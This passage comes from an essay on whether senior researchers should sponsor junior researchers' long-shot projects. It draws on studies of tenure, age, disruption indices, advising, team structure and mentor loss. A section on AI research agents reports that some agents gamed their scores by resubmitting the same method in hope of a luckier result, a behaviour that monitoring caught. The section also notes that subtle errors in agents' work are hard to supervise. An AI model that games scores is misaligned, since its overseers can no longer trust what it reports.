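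It is hard to make people believe a promise of freedom. AFFINE, a month-long seminar in the Czech countryside in spring 2026, gathered thirty people to think about the foundations of alignment. It had mentors but didn't pair them with participants, who mostly taught one another and used an app to list the topics they could explain. The organisers told everyone that nobody would judge them on output. AFFINE reports that participants didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped to tell them outright to do ambitious theory and avoid anything they could make real progress on in a month.

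AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* proposed following the seminar with another eleven months of support for about ten participants, at a total cost of up to $1.6 million. The organisers thought it very likely that none of the participants would produce clearly promising research. Few sponsors would endorse a project with those odds. Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research, commented that the proposal had no model of the skills people needed. His own students had escaped the hard problem by studying linear algebra, where the path was clear. A supervisor can notice this and object, but so can a critic who has no power over the student's topic, if the student is willing to listen.

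Someone must still decide whom to pay. Choosing people and letting them pick the topic, as Kelly did with his recruits at Bell Labs, avoids asking a senior researcher to approve a strange idea. But a newcomer has little besides the idea to be judged on, and a funder who looks at the person's record may also refuse, as Coefficient Giving did with Mehta.

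## The case for senior researchers taking the long shots themselves

A professor with tenure, a permanent university post, can start on an odd idea without first persuading a funder to pay their salary, and will still have a job if the idea fails. Advocates of this view conclude that the professor should try the idea themselves rather than pass the career risk to a student.

Suppose each long shot takes four years and has a 10% chance of working. A professor with 28 years left before retirement could try seven, one after another, and have a 52% chance of at least one success, while a doctoral student has time for only one. A lab head could get the same odds in four years by giving seven students a long shot each, but most of those students would leave without a successful project.

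A professor who has to spend years of their own time on a project also has good reason to estimate the odds carefully and to stop when the evidence turns against it. When a student does the work, the professor loses much less by being too optimistic, and a student who is new to the field can't easily tell that the estimate is too high.

Researchers without job security make the same argument from their own experience. In University Affairs' *Scientists can’t take risks until they are in their 40s*, the lab head who valued a long PhD describes a floor of laboratories at the Cambridge Stem Cell Institute run by early-career researchers. Their salaries came from four- or five-year grants, and the university promised nothing afterwards. The lab head was trying to combine biophysics with stem cell biology, but only because a second grant had provided extra money and two more years. Without that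 grant, the lab head says, trying would have been "absolutely silly".

### What professors do after tenure

If security encourages long shots, professors should become bolder once they have tenure. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) follows 12,611 academics in 15 disciplines who received tenure at American universities between 2012 and 2015, and compares each person's papers from the five years before tenure with those from the five years after.

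Tripodi and colleagues found that academics' publication rates climbed until about the year before tenure, then stayed high in laboratory subjects and fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. They counted a paper as novel if it drew on journals that are rarely cited together, and as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its subfield and year. After tenure, the share of novel papers rose and the share of hits fell. About two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic, and nearly all kept at least one old one. Those who took up a new topic had more hits with it than with their later papers on old ones.

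This is roughly what the argument from security predicts, and it fits the earlier finding that longer grants encourage risk more among tenured professors than untenured ones. But output changed abruptly around tenure, whereas novelty rose without a clear break, so growing experience might explain the rise just as well. Tripodi and colleagues call their results correlational, and their sample excludes researchers who were refused tenure.

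It is also unclear who did the risky work. A paper counts towards a professor's record even if a student ran every experiment. Laboratory subjects have larger teams, and more of their papers include someone who first published less than two years earlier. A professor's new topic may therefore be a student's first project. The rise in novelty could mean that tenured professors take more risks themselves or that they give more risky projects to junior researchers.

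### Whether boldness fades with age

The main evidence against relying on senior researchers is a study of 12.5 million scientists that Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans published in *Science* in May 2026. The study covered scientists who had published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020, and counted each one's academic age from their first paper (Steimer 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*).

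Novelty rose with age, much as Tripodi and colleagues found it did after tenure, but disruption fell. A paper's disruption score is high when later papers cite it without citing what it built on, which may mean that it has replaced the older work. Among the 64,385 scientists with careers of at least forty years, the chance of writing one of the most disruptive 10% of papers fell sharply with age in every field. Scientists also cited older work as they aged, by about a month for each year of their careers. Pittwire (2026) reports that the paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before their first paper.

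Senior researchers' long shots may therefore tend to combine existing ideas in unusual ways, and less often try to overturn them. Fame seems to make this tendency worse. In an earlier analysis, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) found that people whose most cited paper came in their first five years shifted to older literature faster than those whose biggest success came after twenty. Researchers who succeed early would usually have the most protection, so the people who can most safely take risks may be the most attached to what they already know.

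Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, think the index can't support such conclusions. It equals (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*), where *i* is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only the references. A work with just three citations can therefore count as "disruptive". If two of the citing papers cite none of its references, one cites both, and no other papers cite the references, the score is 0.33.

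Using the *Science* study's own data, Larrègue and Gingras found positive scores for 57.5% of articles from Iraq and 26.9% from China, although researchers in the two countries had almost the same average academic age. They suspect that the index reflects differences in citing habits. They also dispute the study's claim that the end of mandatory retirement for professors in the United States in 1994 pushed American scientists towards older literature. They extended the series and found that references had been getting older for decades in both the United States and Britain, with no visible jump after 1994.

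In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025), scores on several alternative citation indices also decline with academic age, though a change in how people cite could affect all of them at once. Comparing all old scientists with all young ones may even understate the decline. According to Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers*, the least innovative researchers tend to stop publishing early, which leaves a stronger group among the old.

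Neither the tenure study nor the study of 12.5 million careers measures project risk. Both count published papers, and a failed long shot may never produce one. A professor who spent five years on an instrument that never worked could therefore look the same in the data as one who spent them on committees.

Cui and colleagues open their 2022 paper with Einstein, who transformed physics in his twenties, searched unsuccessfully for a unified field theory from mid-career, and spent his later years criticising quantum mechanics. They use him as an example of ageing, but he is also a good example of a protected researcher taking a long shot himself, because his career could survive decades of failure, unlike a young physicist's. Some of the paradoxes he raised against quantum mechanics turned out to be real effects.

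Staying in one field may matter as much as getting older to how disruptive a scientist's work is. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how quickly scientists enter new fields as they publish more. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, reached about 65% more fields each time his number of papers doubled, compared with about 17% for Giovanni Abbiendi, a specialist physicist. Among 87,419 scientists with careers of forty years or more, disruption declined with age for everyone, but the quarter who moved between fields most were about as disruptive late in their careers as the quarter who moved least were at the start.

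The movers also published fewer papers, which a tenured professor's career can withstand but a postdoc's usually can't. This supports the argument from job security, provided the professor takes the long shot in an unfamiliar area. However, the evidence depends on the same disputed index, and two of the people behind it also worked on the *Science* study.

### Finding the time

A professor who can spare one day a week would need twenty years to do what a student does in four. Steimer reports that leadership, administration and reviewing also leave senior scientists less time to keep up with new research. Many haven't done the practical work for years and would be slower at it than a good student. If a project needs thousands of hours at a bench, delegating it is often the only way to get the senior researcher's idea tried.

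A lab could delegate a long shot to a technician or staff scientist with a permanent contract instead of a student, so that they would still have a job if it failed. A researcher who commented on the University Affairs article pointed out that some research posts in Germany come with guaranteed funding. But a lab that depends on four-year grants can't offer anyone a permanent post.

Senior researchers are better suited to long shots that need more thought than labour. The Dutch mathematics professor could test a new method before hiring anyone, whereas an experimental scientist usually can't do that alone.

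### AI agents in place of juniors

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may give senior researchers another way to find time for long shots. In fields where experiments run on computers, including much of alignment, a senior researcher can supply the idea, have agents do the work, and check on it once a day. This also avoids risking four years of a student's time on a project that may fail.

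The best evidence for this comes from a study by Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner that included the jailbreak experiment described earlier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, teams of five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

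Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method for one of seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. For long shots, the difference in cost matters more. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150, so a team of five agents working for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, plus the hardware for training. At that price, a senior researcher can afford to try nine odd ideas that all fail.

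The agents could tell after every attempt whether they were getting closer. Many long shots, especially theoretical ones, don't provide that feedback. The agents also settled on familiar approaches, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy were versions of the same one. When Chen and colleagues added a judge that rejected unoriginal proposals, the winning methods became more novel than the human ideas. In open-ended audits, the more novel method did much better against power-seeking but worse against sycophancy. So a senior researcher can push agents towards stranger ideas, but has to ask for them and accept that some will do worse.

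Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent, also running on Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and a budget for experiments. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents wrote papers, which researchers from the original teams reviewed as if for a leading conference.

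The reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 colleagues who had predicted how the engineering would go, 9 expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents failed in a way that is especially bad for long shots. Each began with its most ambitious hypothesis, ran a small test, and abandoned the idea within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same ways.

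Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some of them. The more important limitation here is that they deliberately gave the agents no scientific advice. A senior researcher who checked in on the first evening could have said that the test was too small to settle anything and told the agent to run it properly. That would take far less time than doing the experiments, but it would still take up mentors' attention, which is already too limited to cover enough juniors.

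Checking the results is harder. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), much alignment research consists of tasks that are hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. In the study by Chen and colleagues, monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. That kind of cheating is easy to recognise where a score exists, but a mistaken theory may look exactly like a successful long shot until somebody has worked on it for months.

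### What juniors would lose

Kirgis and colleagues could rely on their two reviewers because both had worked on the same questions for months. One of them, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed. If seniors give their long shots to agents, students avoid the career risk, but they also miss the chance to jump to conclusions like that and be corrected, which is much of how they would develop research taste.

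One commenter on the University Affairs article took about five years to finish a PhD because a technique failed and had to be changed before it gave any results. The commenter says the troubleshooting skills learned then made later changes of field possible. This is one person's recollection, but a safe project would probably not have taught those skills. The agents are also best at the engineering that seniors have traditionally hired juniors to do, and weakest at judgement. If that continues, labs will have less reason to pay for the work through which juniors develop judgement, and fewer people will later be able to tell when an agent has given up too soon.

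But juniors can use agents too. The monthly computing budget that MATS offered each fellow would cover about eight of those five-agent runs, not counting hardware. A fellow whose idea fails in two days can work out why before trying another. Chen was an Anthropic fellow at the time of the study, and people still had to make many of the project's decisions, such as which behaviours to test and what counted as cheating. A fellow who makes those choices and argues about them with a mentor is still practising research taste, even though agents run the experiments. Agents don't help a student who is building an instrument by hand, and the supervisor still has to choose between risking years of the student's time and finding someone with a permanent job to do the work.

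## Do junior and senior researchers together try bolder ideas?

If a senior researcher's backing frees a junior one to take risks, papers with a junior lead and a senior backer should be bolder than papers by other teams. Several groups have tested something close to this on very large collections of papers. None of them looked at AI alignment separately. They had to rely on publication data such as author order, the words in abstracts and citations, so they couldn't tell whether the senior researcher had protected the junior one.

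### Who picks up new ideas first

In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (2019), Packalen and Bhattacharya dated ideas by the words used to describe them. Their program listed every string of one to three words in the titles and abstracts of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946, more than 20 million of them, and recorded when each string first appeared and how often it appeared afterwards. The most popular was "polymerase chain reaction", the DNA-copying technique, which occurs in more than 176,000 titles or abstracts according to Nature News' *Young scientists lead the way on fresh ideas* (2015). A paper scored well if it used a term like this before most others did.

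They then worked out each author's career age, the number of years since the author's first paper. The chance of trying a new idea peaked within a few years of that paper and declined steadily afterwards. According to the science blog Nintil, researchers just starting out cite new ideas about 22% of the time, and those forty years into their careers about 15% of the time. That drop of nearly a third is spread over a whole career, so a scientist's career age is a poor guide to whether their next paper will try something new.

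Biomedical papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to try newer ideas, ahead of those by all-young teams. In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author usually runs the laboratory. Nature News reported that the best partner for a young first author was a mid-career last author, so the finding doesn't particularly favour the most senior professors. Packalen and Bhattacharya thought the results supported funding young researchers, but they also warned against "unconditional idolatry of youth over experience".

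They found no support for the claim that tenure makes scientists more willing to try new ideas. In a passage quoted by Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, they wrote that senior scientists tried new ideas only when working with younger, often untenured people. Tripodi and colleagues found more novelty after tenure, but they measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals, and a professor can combine two old ideas in an unusual way without trying a new one.

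### Early adopters and long shots

A researcher can try a new idea early without backing a long shot. A biologist who took up the polymerase chain reaction soon after its invention was trying something new, but it was probably a good bet. Packalen and Bhattacharya were interested in people willing to try ideas that others had proposed, because they think a field advances when enough people do that.

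Their method also leaves out bets that failed. To make sure they weren't just measuring fashion, they checked their results on ideas that had lasted. A student's four years of work on a promising idea that everyone later forgot would not count, although most long shots end that way.

Adopting new ideas early carries some risk, even if a team's odds of success are far better than one in ten. In *New Ideas in Invention*, a companion study of American patents from 1836 to 2010, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2015) note that new ideas are often "raw and poorly understood" at first. Inventions that built on them early were still more likely to lead to further inventions than those that relied on older ideas.

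The physicist Paul Ginsparg, who founded an online archive of scientific papers, raised another doubt in an interview with Nature News. He said established researchers may fit a new idea into their existing methods and mention it deep in the paper, where a program that searches only titles and abstracts would miss it.

Less innovative researchers leave research early, which also distorts these age comparisons. Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023), in *Publish or Perish*, point out that Packalen and Bhattacharya did not control for ability. Using 5.6 million biomedical articles, they compared each scientist's work at different career ages and analyzed first and last authors separately. Papers with the youngest first authors drew 19 more citations than those with the oldest, and papers with the youngest last authors drew 14 more. Older authors also used fewer new concepts.

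Citations measure influence, not boldness, but the method is more careful. The results give little support to the idea that a very senior last author improves the work. They don't rule out a benefit from pairing, because the main equation adds the first author's experience to the last author's and has no term for the combination. Two researchers could each be past their best by this measure and still do better together than either would with someone else.

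### Doctoral students and their advisers

Author order shows only roughly who supervised whom. In *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, Hong, Liu and Ni (2026) identified supervisors directly by matching doctoral dissertations to lists of faculty. Their data cover 250,838 pairs of advisers and students at 312 American universities, where the students graduated between 2006 and 2019. They classed advisers as early-career if they were within ten years of their own PhD for most of the student's training, and as late-career if they were more than twenty years past it.

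During their doctorates, students of late-career advisers did slightly more disruptive work than students of early-career advisers. Their disruption scores, adjusted for field and year, averaged 0.006 higher (likely range 0.003 to 0.010). The difference is probably real, but the sample is large enough that even a trivial difference would show up clearly.

It also disappeared once Hong and colleagues controlled for how disruptive the adviser's own papers were. They counted only papers published up to the year before the student arrived, so the student's work could not have improved the adviser's record. On this evidence, an early-career adviser with an equally disruptive record would have students who did about as well. For a student hoping to do disruptive work, an adviser's publications are therefore a better guide than the adviser's age.

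In the five years after graduation, students with mid- or late-career advisers had an advantage only in the upper part of the range of disruption scores. In the lower part, students of early-career advisers scored higher. Hong and colleagues conclude that senior advisers help students who already lean strongly towards disruptive research. Another possible explanation is that senior advisers' students take bigger risks, which would produce more very high and very low scores. That would suggest that sponsorship encourages bolder work, but a low disruption score means only that a paper built on earlier work, not that a long shot failed. The adviser's own record also again explains most of the advantage at the top.

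The same students published less during the doctorate, by about 6% of the average for their field and year, and their papers drew fewer citations. Students of early-career advisers had 27.5% higher odds of getting a faculty post in the United States within five years than students of late-career advisers, and 16.2% higher than students of mid-career advisers. Most of these gaps narrowed but remained when Hong and colleagues compared students with similar publication records.

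Among graduates who got faculty posts, students of late-career advisers sometimes had better odds of a job at a highly ranked university, though only in certain fields and bands of the ranking. Students of late-career advisers were also more likely to work with the adviser's collaborators, without the adviser, after graduating. In mathematics and computing, their odds of doing so were 24% higher than those of students of early-career advisers, but in medicine and health the pattern was reversed. Connections are one of the things a sponsor is supposed to supply, and this study has stronger evidence for them than for bolder research.

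### Teams with many beginners

Other research suggests that juniors do their most disruptive work on teams with few seniors. Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, analysed 29 million articles published between 1941 and 2020 and defined a beginner as an author who had never published before. Teams with a larger share of beginners tended to write more disruptive papers, in all 19 disciplines and all eight decades. Papers tended to be less disruptive when a larger share of the team had been publishing for more than ten years.

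Both relationships are weak. The correlation with disruption was 0.11 for the share of beginners and −0.08 for senior authors. The share of beginners therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation between papers. The pattern is very consistent, but using it to guess which of two papers was more disruptive would work little better than chance.

Beginners did better with early-career colleagues than with senior ones, and disruption was highest when everyone on the team was a beginner. Packalen and Bhattacharya found that young scientists tried newer ideas with an experienced partner, but the two studies measured different kinds of boldness. Theirs counted only new terms that became popular, and an experienced partner may be good at spotting which ideas will catch on. Beginners working without senior colleagues tend to cite less popular work and journals that scientists seldom cite together.

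Some of the beginners' advantage may come from how the score is calculated. Larrègue and Gingras explain that it depends partly on how many later papers cite a paper's references but not the paper itself. Suppose ten later papers cite a study, eight of them without citing any of its references. If another 590 papers cite only the references, the score is (8 − 2) / 600, or 0.01. If the study had relied on obscure work that only ten other papers cite, the score would be (8 − 2) / 20, or 0.30, even though the study itself was cited in the same way. Teams with more beginners cite less popular work, so their scores could be higher for this reason alone.

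Kamal and Baten checked their result with a measure that avoids this problem because it depends only on which journals a paper cites together. Beginner-heavy teams also made more unusual combinations by that measure. However, the measure can't distinguish a daring combination from one made by someone who hasn't yet learned what the field considers relevant.

Earlier work on newcomers also points the other way. *How Are Academic Age, Productivity and Collaboration Related to Citing Behavior* found that newcomers to a field cited somewhat older references than others did in every field studied except robotics. One suggested reason was that newcomers need acceptance from senior gatekeepers, but a more likely one was that they have to show they know the foundations, especially in papers taken from a dissertation. Kamal and Baten found no consistent relationship between the share of beginners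 and the age of the references.

They did find that beginners produced more disruptive papers when their co-authors had a disruptive track record. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' finding about advisers, and it is probably the most useful result for someone choosing a sponsor. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both studies took their disruption scores from the same database, SciSciNet, and any errors in it would affect both.

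### Who leads and who helps

A senior researcher might choose the question and have a junior one collect the data, or the two might plan the study and write the paper together. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, tried to tell these arrangements apart using authors' statements of who did what.

They collected 89,575 such self-reports from four journals and counted conceiving, designing, supervising and writing as leading roles, and collecting data or commenting on drafts as support. A team's lead ratio is the share of its authors who had a leading role. If two of five authors helped to conceive the study or write the paper, the ratio is 0.4, which is about the average in their data. They then trained a model to estimate the ratio for 16.4 million papers without self-reports.

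Flat teams, in which most members lead, produced more novel papers and were less likely to just develop existing ideas. Their papers drew fewer citations in the first ten years and more after twenty. The pattern held when the same person worked on different teams of the same size, so adventurous people joining flat teams doesn't fully explain it. Xu and colleagues still say the causes are unclear. They suggest a team could become more innovative by giving its junior scientists leading roles, without hiring or firing anyone.

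This evidence counts against a student only carrying out a professor's plan, and a long shot that a senior researcher designs and hands to a junior could easily become that. It doesn't count against having a senior sponsor, because a professor and a student who both shape the project form a completely flat team of two.

Xu and colleagues' model infers each author's role partly from career age, citations and number of earlier papers, because leaders and supporters differ on these. It may therefore mistake an unknown student who led a project for a supporter in the 16.4 million papers where nobody declared their role. The model identifies roles correctly about four times in five, but it may do worst with juniors who led projects, the group that matters for this question.

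*Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021) measured hierarchy by the gaps between team members' career ages. In computer science, physics, library science and sociology, teams with more senior members had greater impact if the gaps were small. A first-year student and a professor thirty years ahead would count as a steep hierarchy, however equally they shared the work. The outcome measured was impact, which both safe and bold projects can achieve.

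### Why papers can't show the cause

Senior advisers' students could produce bold work more often even if the advisers had no effect on them, because students and advisers choose each other. Suppose bold students produce bold work 30% of the time and cautious students 10% of the time, whoever supervises them. If 40 of every 100 students who join senior advisers are bold, compared with 20 of every 100 who join junior ones, the senior advisers' students will produce bold work 18% of the time and the junior advisers' students 14%.

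Hong and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing students who had similar publication records before the doctorate and entered similarly ranked universities at the same time. But most people have published little or nothing before a PhD, and nobody had recorded how adventurous the students were. A student's disruptiveness could match the adviser's because the adviser taught it, or because the student chose the adviser after reading their papers.

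Author order is also a rough guide to who led. In *Trends in diversity of scientific authorship by ethnicity, sex and age*, a study of an English biomedical research centre, first authors tended to be young and last authors old, but position also depended on factors such as rank, discipline and institutional policy. Drivas (2024) found in *The evolution of order of authorship based on researchers' age* that, since the 1990s, small teams have become more likely to put the most junior person first and the most senior last. A young first author in 1985 may therefore have had a different role from one in 2015.

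Even a perfect record of who did what would not show who had the idea or who protected it. Evans backed the emergent misalignment work mostly by making time for an odd result. In the data, that project looks the same as one in which a senior author assigned the topic and set a deadline.

Databases sometimes split one scientist's papers between two records, so a professor with thirty years of publications can appear to be a beginner. Yu and colleagues dropped every article whose last author seemed to have no earlier papers, partly because they suspected such errors.

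The most serious gap, as in the tenure study, is the lack of data on failures that never led to a paper. If one team tries twenty long shots with a 5% chance each, and another tries five with a 20% chance each, both can expect one success. Their published records would look the same, although the first team tried four times as many. A senior co-author might also know how to get something publishable out of a failure, which would make a bold project look cautious.

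### What would settle it

Some researchers have looked for unplanned changes in collaborations. Steimer reports that a team studying 12.5 million careers examined the unexpected collaborations that arise when scientists move to a new university. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the economist Esposito found that losing an early-career colleague hurt inventors' patents. Hong and colleagues plan to compare students who had the same adviser at different points in the adviser's career. That would remove fixed differences between advisers, but an adviser who becomes famous attracts different students.

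These designs deal with who works with whom, but they still count only finished papers and patents. A better study would start from a list of projects as people begin them. Nintil examined one such list, drawn from the book *Scientific Freedom* by Donald Braben, who ran Venture Research, a programme funded by the oil company BP. It gives the approximate ages of the scientists Braben backed because he thought they might do something new. Twelve of the 26 awards had a single recipient each, and the youngest of these recipients was 34. All eight scientists aged 30 or under shared an award with someone older, and Nintil notes that most of the young scientists were students of the older ones. Braben evidently thought such pairs were worth funding, but the list doesn't include the applicants he turned down, so it can't show whether the pairs had bolder ideas than juniors who applied alone.

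An experiment could test whether backing from senior researchers leads junior ones to try bolder ideas. A funder would pay several hundred junior researchers the same salary for the same period. Half, chosen at random, would get a senior sponsor who promised in writing to find them another year's pay and vouch for them if their project failed. The other half would get a mentor of similar standing who gave advice but made no promises. Everyone would then choose a project, and outside experts who didn't know which group each person was in would estimate its chance of success and its value if it worked.

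The study should compare project choices first, because they can be measured within months and with fewer people than comparing success rates would need. If 20% of the juniors with mentors chose a long shot, and 35% of those with sponsors did, about 140 people in each group would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a rise in successful projects from 10% to 15%, it would need nearly 700 in each. In a third group, the funder would guarantee the extra year without involving a senior researcher, which would show whether juniors need a sponsor or only the money.

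MATS could run a small version in alignment. Most applicants for its funded extension already get one, so it could promise the extension to a random half of its fellows at the start, regardless of what they produce in the first ten weeks. At the size of its Summer 2026 programme, it would need three rounds to reach 280 people. Because fellows live and work together, those without the guarantee would soon hear about it, which might make them more cautious than usual and exaggerate the effect. Giving the guarantee to whole streams would reduce that problem but require more rounds.

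Any such study would also have to follow everyone for several years, including people who left research. A sponsor who persuaded many juniors to try long shots would look successful as soon as the juniors chose their projects, but finding out what happened to those whose projects failed would take much longer.

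## Who pays when a long shot fails

A sponsor who offers cover to a junior researcher promises to take on some of their career risk. The sponsor has done so only if they lose something the junior researcher would otherwise have lost, which is hard to judge until the arrangement ends. It can end because the project fails or succeeds, because the sponsor leaves or dies, or because a result turns out to be false.

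### When the project fails

Failed projects seldom leave a public trace, but researchers who leave academia can be identified because they disappear from the records of who trained whom. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025) used such records in *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* to follow researchers trained in large and small groups. Those from large groups did better if they stayed in academia, but they were significantly less likely to stay. People whose mentors published a lot were also less likely to stay, and the pattern held at universities of different prestige.

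*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, studied 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. A person's group size was the number of people the same mentor had trained within five years of that person's graduation. The top quarter by size in each graduating year counted as big and the bottom quarter as small. A person "survived" if they trained at least one researcher of their own in the next 25 years. In the 1990s, survival was 30 to 40% lower for people from big groups than for people from small ones. For physics in 1990, Physics World gives survival rates of 61% from small groups and 33% from large ones.

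Suppose those two physics rates applied to twenty students. If one professor trained all of them in a large group, six or seven would survive. If four professors trained five each, about twelve would, or three per professor. The professor with the large group would still have more successful former students than any of the four, and so could sincerely believe that a big lab is good for students even though most of them leave.

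At those rates, people from the large group who stayed would have to do nearly twice as well to make up for those who left. Those who stayed did get more citations a year, and they were overrepresented among the most cited scientists. But when Xing and colleagues counted everyone, including those who left, people from small groups averaged more citations a year in all three subjects. The large groups' advantage among the most cited also fell by more than half in chemistry and physics between the 1960s and the early 1990s.

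A lab that gave every student a long shot would produce much the same pattern, with a few outstanding careers and many short ones. That doesn't prove that failed long shots drove people out, because plenty of large groups do safe work and the dropouts include people who left for good jobs in industry. Xing and colleagues also matched people from big and small groups who had similar early careers, including the number of papers they had published, and those from big groups were still less likely to stay in academia. A lack of results therefore can't be the whole explanation.

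They think the main cause is that busy mentors have little time for each person. In big groups, survivors had written more papers with the mentor during their training than dropouts had. That fits their explanation, but luck would have the same effect, because a student whose project fails has no paper to write. In small groups, survivors and dropouts had written about the same number, which suggests that a student there could have a thin record and still go on to a career. Hong and colleagues found that early-career advisers' students were more likely to get faculty posts, which may have a similar cause, since new professors tend to have fewer students.

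The number of people who depend on one mentor may matter more than the size of the lab. Roberta Sinatra, who worked on both versions of the study, suggested in the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025) that students in large groups compete fiercely for the mentor's time. NERDS (2025), a Copenhagen research group that took part, describes itself as fairly big but with several mentors who aren't too busy. It jokes that this combines the best of both worlds, but offers no figures.

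Funders could instead pay for more groups and keep them small. Ginther, who has studied how team size affects scientists' careers, suggested in *Larger teams in academic research worsen career prospects, study finds* (2024) that this might be better for both discovery and careers. But for long shots, if five professors with four students each replaced one professor with twenty, the expected number of successes would stay the same, while each professor would have only a 34% chance of seeing at least one. Fewer professors could then risk backing such projects.

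### When the sponsor leaves or dies

Much of a sponsor's protection depends on the sponsor still being there. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, measured what happens to collaborators when an eminent scientist dies suddenly. From a list of about 10,000 leading American life scientists, they identified 112 who died this way between 1979 and 2003 while still doing research. The average one died at 57 and had worked with 47 co-authors. Unlike most collaborations, these ended for reasons unrelated to how the work was going.

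Azoulay and colleagues matched the co-authors of star scientists who died with similar co-authors of living stars, then compared their output before and after each death. Across 5,267 pairs of star and co-author, the bereaved co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and stayed down.

The co-authors seem to have lost mainly a source of ideas. Those who worked on subjects close to the star's suffered the most. The star's former trainees suffered no more than the rest, and neither did co-authors whose star had been well connected at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. If eminent scientists mattered mostly for the grants and favours they could arrange, those two groups should have been hit hardest.

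This is weak reassurance for a junior researcher, because everyone in the sample taught at a medical school. The sample included only former trainees who had gone on to get faculty posts, so a student who lost a supervisor in the third year of a long shot and then left science would not appear. A researcher with a post and a grant can absorb a drop of 5 to 8%, but a postdoc whose salary came from the dead scientist's grant might have to stop work.

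Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist, spent more than twenty years at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) without a secure post. She wanted to use messenger RNA (mRNA) as a medicine. mRNA carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. According to De George, in Penn's alumni magazine, the prevailing view was that mRNA broke down too easily in the body. The cardiologist Elliot Barnathan hired her in 1989, when she was junior in rank but already experienced, and she tried to bring mRNA into whatever the laboratory was doing.

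Barnathan gave Karikó a laboratory to work in, but her grant applications failed. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2023) reports that after five years Penn told her it would not promote her. Penn then demoted her, in 1995 according to the Academy of Achievement. Barnathan did not leave Penn for industry until 1997, so his support had kept her research going but could not protect her rank.

His departure left her with no grants and no obvious place to go. David Langer, a colleague, persuaded the head of neurosurgery to hire her. In 1999 Sean Grady arrived in the department and soon told her he was worried about her lack of funding. As Langer later explained the reasoning, the $35,000 spent on Karikó could instead support a new scientist who might discover something. Managing a department like a portfolio in this way works against anyone whose long shot is taking a long time.

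Drew Weissman, who had come to Penn in 1997 to study the immune system, got to know Karikó while queuing for a photocopier. He had money for a new laboratory and began to wonder whether mRNA could help his own research. In 2005 they reported how to modify mRNA so that it no longer provoked inflammation. The discovery later made the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 possible and won the pair a Nobel Prize in 2023. Weissman was more of a partner than a sponsor, and his money didn't secure her job.

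In 2010 Penn refused to reinstate Karikó as a faculty member, then relented when she appealed. Three years later she returned from time away to find that people acting on Grady's instructions had packed up her laboratory and moved it. She left for BioNTech, the German company that later developed a Covid vaccine with Pfizer. After she won the Nobel Prize, Fortune (2023) reported her saying that Penn had forced her to retire. The university responded with a statement thanking her for her contributions.

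Most of this account comes from Karikó's memoir and from eight colleagues who sympathised with her, and the administrators might give a different one. But each time a backer left or lost influence, she had to find another, and only she lost rank. The project survived partly because she could move it from cardiology to neurosurgery and into a partnership with Weissman. That would have been much harder if the work had depended on an instrument bolted to the floor.

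Penn was not clearly wrong to stop paying Karikó. David Scales, who worked in her and Weissman's laboratory as an undergraduate, pointed out that Penn did what most similar institutions do, providing some money at the start and then expecting outside grants. If mRNA had never worked, few people would have criticised the decision. A university that supported everyone who kept failing to win grants would fund many projects that came to nothing, along with an occasional success like Karikó's.

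### When the project succeeds

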